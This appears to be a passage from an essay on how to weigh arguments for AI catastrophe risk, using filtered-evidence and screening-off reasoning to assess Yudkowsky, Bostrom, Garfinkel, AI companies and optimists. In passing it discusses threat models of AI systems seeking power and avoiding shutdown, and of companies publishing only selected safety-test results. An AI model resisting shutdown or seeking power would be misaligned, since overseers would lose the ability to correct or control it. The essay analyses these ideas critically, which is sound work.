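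Yudkowsky (2007) used a similar example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and you think both are equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If they picked those three tosses in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they are reporting every head, the other seven were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

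*Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* describes a statistical model in which a weak argument for a view can rationally lower someone's confidence in it, because they infer that nothing better was available. In the invented example, if readers knew that the advocate had reported every favourable consideration, they could infer from the five reported that the other fifteen were unfavourable. The ratio would then be 1.5⁵ ÷ 1.5¹⁵, or about 1 to 58.

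Readers who can examine all twenty considerations no longer need to know anything about the advocate. If twelve point towards catastrophe and eight point away, the ratio is 1.5¹² ÷ 1.5⁸, or about 5. If the numbers are the other way round, it is about 1 to 5. The advocate's motives affected which five considerations readers heard about, but they have no effect on the count of all twenty. (If the advocate also chose the twenty, the problem returns, which is why it helps to have critics who can add what is missing.)

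Yudkowsky pointed out that people annoyed by an opposing argument usually already know their own side's best arguments, so they have no reason to imagine further evidence in their favour. Selective presentation of evidence matters most to someone hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side.

Several of the actual arguments for AI risk overlap, as Ngo came to recognise, so multiplying their ratios as though they were independent would exaggerate their combined strength even if nobody had selected them.

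### What readers can check and what they must take on trust

Yudkowsky explained in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) why a good argument makes its source less important. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, the geologist is more credible. But if both give full technical arguments that are equally good and that you can follow, the geologist has little advantage left. In symbols, P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument).

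He compared this to a wet pavement. If a sprinkler runs only at night, learning that it is night is evidence that the pavement is slippery. Once you know whether the sprinkler is on, the time of day adds no further evidence. Similarly, an expert's belief is useful because it suggests that good arguments exist, and it adds little once you have the arguments.

Yudkowsky allowed for two exceptions, because an expert is more likely to know of any contrary evidence and because some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to develop. Together with the invented example, these exceptions imply that a belief's origin matters most where readers must trust someone's judgement, probabilities or choice of arguments, and least where they can check each step.

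By that rule, the history of the orthogonality thesis hardly matters. Bostrom's argument for it takes a few pages, and readers can decide whether being good at planning determines what someone plans for. They can also check the simplest part of instrumental convergence, that power would help with many goals. Anyone with enough mathematics can check Turner and colleagues' theorem about agents that avoid shutting down. Bostrom's and Turner's arguments would be no worse if the ideas had come to them in dreams, as Kekulé's did.

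But these premises mostly support the weak claim. A stronger claim depends on whether developers will build machines that seek power to a catastrophic degree, and that depends on how closely trained networks resemble idealised agents. Experiments help if the researchers report how often they found nothing. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, for example, reported both how many attempts they ran and how many shortcuts they saw. The six kinds of incident that Yudkowsky and Soares list are harder to weigh, because readers would also need to know how many interactions passed without incident.

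Whether an intelligence explosion would happen is more a matter of judgement. Readers can follow Good's reasoning, but how quickly machines would improve depends on how research works. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated that at length without settling it. Predicting when powerful AI will arrive also requires judgement, because anyone can look up past progress but has to decide how far to extend the trend.

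The claim that AI is hard to make safe depends even more on trust. When Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a plausible plan, most readers could not check every plan for flaws. They had to rely on people who had tried, so it mattered whether those people would have recognised a good plan. MIRI's record, including its admission that its largest project had failed, is relevant to that question.

An overall probability of catastrophe rests almost entirely on trust in the forecaster. Nobody has derived Soares's or Yudkowsky's near-certainty, or a forecast of 1 per cent, from steps that a reader could repeat. A forecaster's earlier predictions and willingness to change their mind are some of the best evidence for judging these numbers, so the disputed histories matter more for the strong claim than for the weak one.

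The importance claim depends partly on reasoning and partly on judgement. The reasoning, that machines able to outthink people at nearly everything would change the world enormously, is easy to follow. Ranking their arrival above everything else that might happen is a judgement, and people who had organised their lives around that prospect were not well placed to make it.

### The same test for sceptics, companies and optimists

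Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought they showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident forecasts. Yudkowsky's early forecast that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone seemed to him strikingly similar to the later one about AI. Garfinkel also argued that being first to an idea can count against someone's reliability, because people can get there early by being more confident than the evidence justifies.

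A commenter objected that anyone who does original work will make mistakes, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a large claim. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's record was a good reason to take his ideas seriously, whatever one thought of his exact probabilities. Garfinkel replied that the probabilities were what now mattered, since it makes a great difference whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 per cent. These positions are compatible, because a reader can take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously for their originality and still discount his numbers for overconfidence.

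Another weakness of Garfinkel's case is that he used the examples that came to mind first, which he himself described as cherry-picked. He later called it a significant oversight not to have explained how he found them, since readers needed to know that to judge how representative they were. Yudkowsky has published so much since 1996 that, whether his overall record is good or bad, a determined critic could find five embarrassing predictions and a determined admirer could find five impressive ones.

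Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, but this has little bearing on their argument that gradient descent differs from evolution, because people who understand machine learning can check it. It matters more for their prediction of a long middle stage in which AI is powerful but can't take over the world, because readers have to trust their judgement about that. Likewise, Goertzel's stake in his own AI project is a poor reason to reject his objections to the Scary Idea, but a fair reason to be cautious about his estimate of the danger.

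AI companies can be on either side of the invented example. A company can run twenty safety tests on a model and publish only five results, choosing good ones to reassure people or alarming ones to make its product sound powerful. Either way, outsiders need to know how many tests it ran. They would learn much more if the company announced its tests beforehand and published every result, or let someone else choose the tests.

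The same rule applies to optimists. Bengio has admitted to motivated reasoning about his own work before 2023, which is a reason to discount his earlier feeling that the danger was remote. The admission doesn't refute the reasons he gave in 2016, which anyone could check against the machines of the time. It would also be unfair to dismiss people who hope that superintelligence will cure ageing merely because they would like to live longer. Others can examine any argument they offer that AI will be safe, but if they offer only confidence, their wish for a longer life is a good reason to give that confidence less weight.

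### Why a clean history is not enough

The genetic fallacy can also make a belief look better than it is. Klement imagines a politician who supports gun control even though it costs her campaign money. Voters may admire her courage, but her courage doesn't show that she is right about gun control. Similarly, someone who reluctantly accepted the danger from AI and gave up a cherished project because of it has given good evidence of sincerity, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do.

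Reluctance may help a little by making people more careful. DiPaolo (2018), in *The word of a reluctant convert*, suggests that someone who resists a conclusion may be less gullible and may consider more alternatives. But he thinks whether to trust them depends on how they conducted the inquiry, so an impartial person who did the same work would deserve about the same trust.

DiPaolo (2020) argues in *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness* that people may treat one change of mind as proof that they are open-minded and then stop listening. The paper compares this to psychologists' finding that people who have behaved well sometimes feel freer to behave badly afterwards. The records don't show whether this happened to Yudkowsky, but his change of mind between 2000 and 2003 can't show how he would treat contrary evidence twenty years later.

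Honest people also make mistakes, as Wei Dai's example of the cryptographers shows, and bad luck can mislead even someone who is honest and reasons perfectly. The honest inquirer in the invented example had no motive to find catastrophe, sampled five considerations fairly and found that all five favoured catastrophe. After seeing this result, someone who first gave the strong claim a 10 per cent chance should think it slightly more likely to be false than true.
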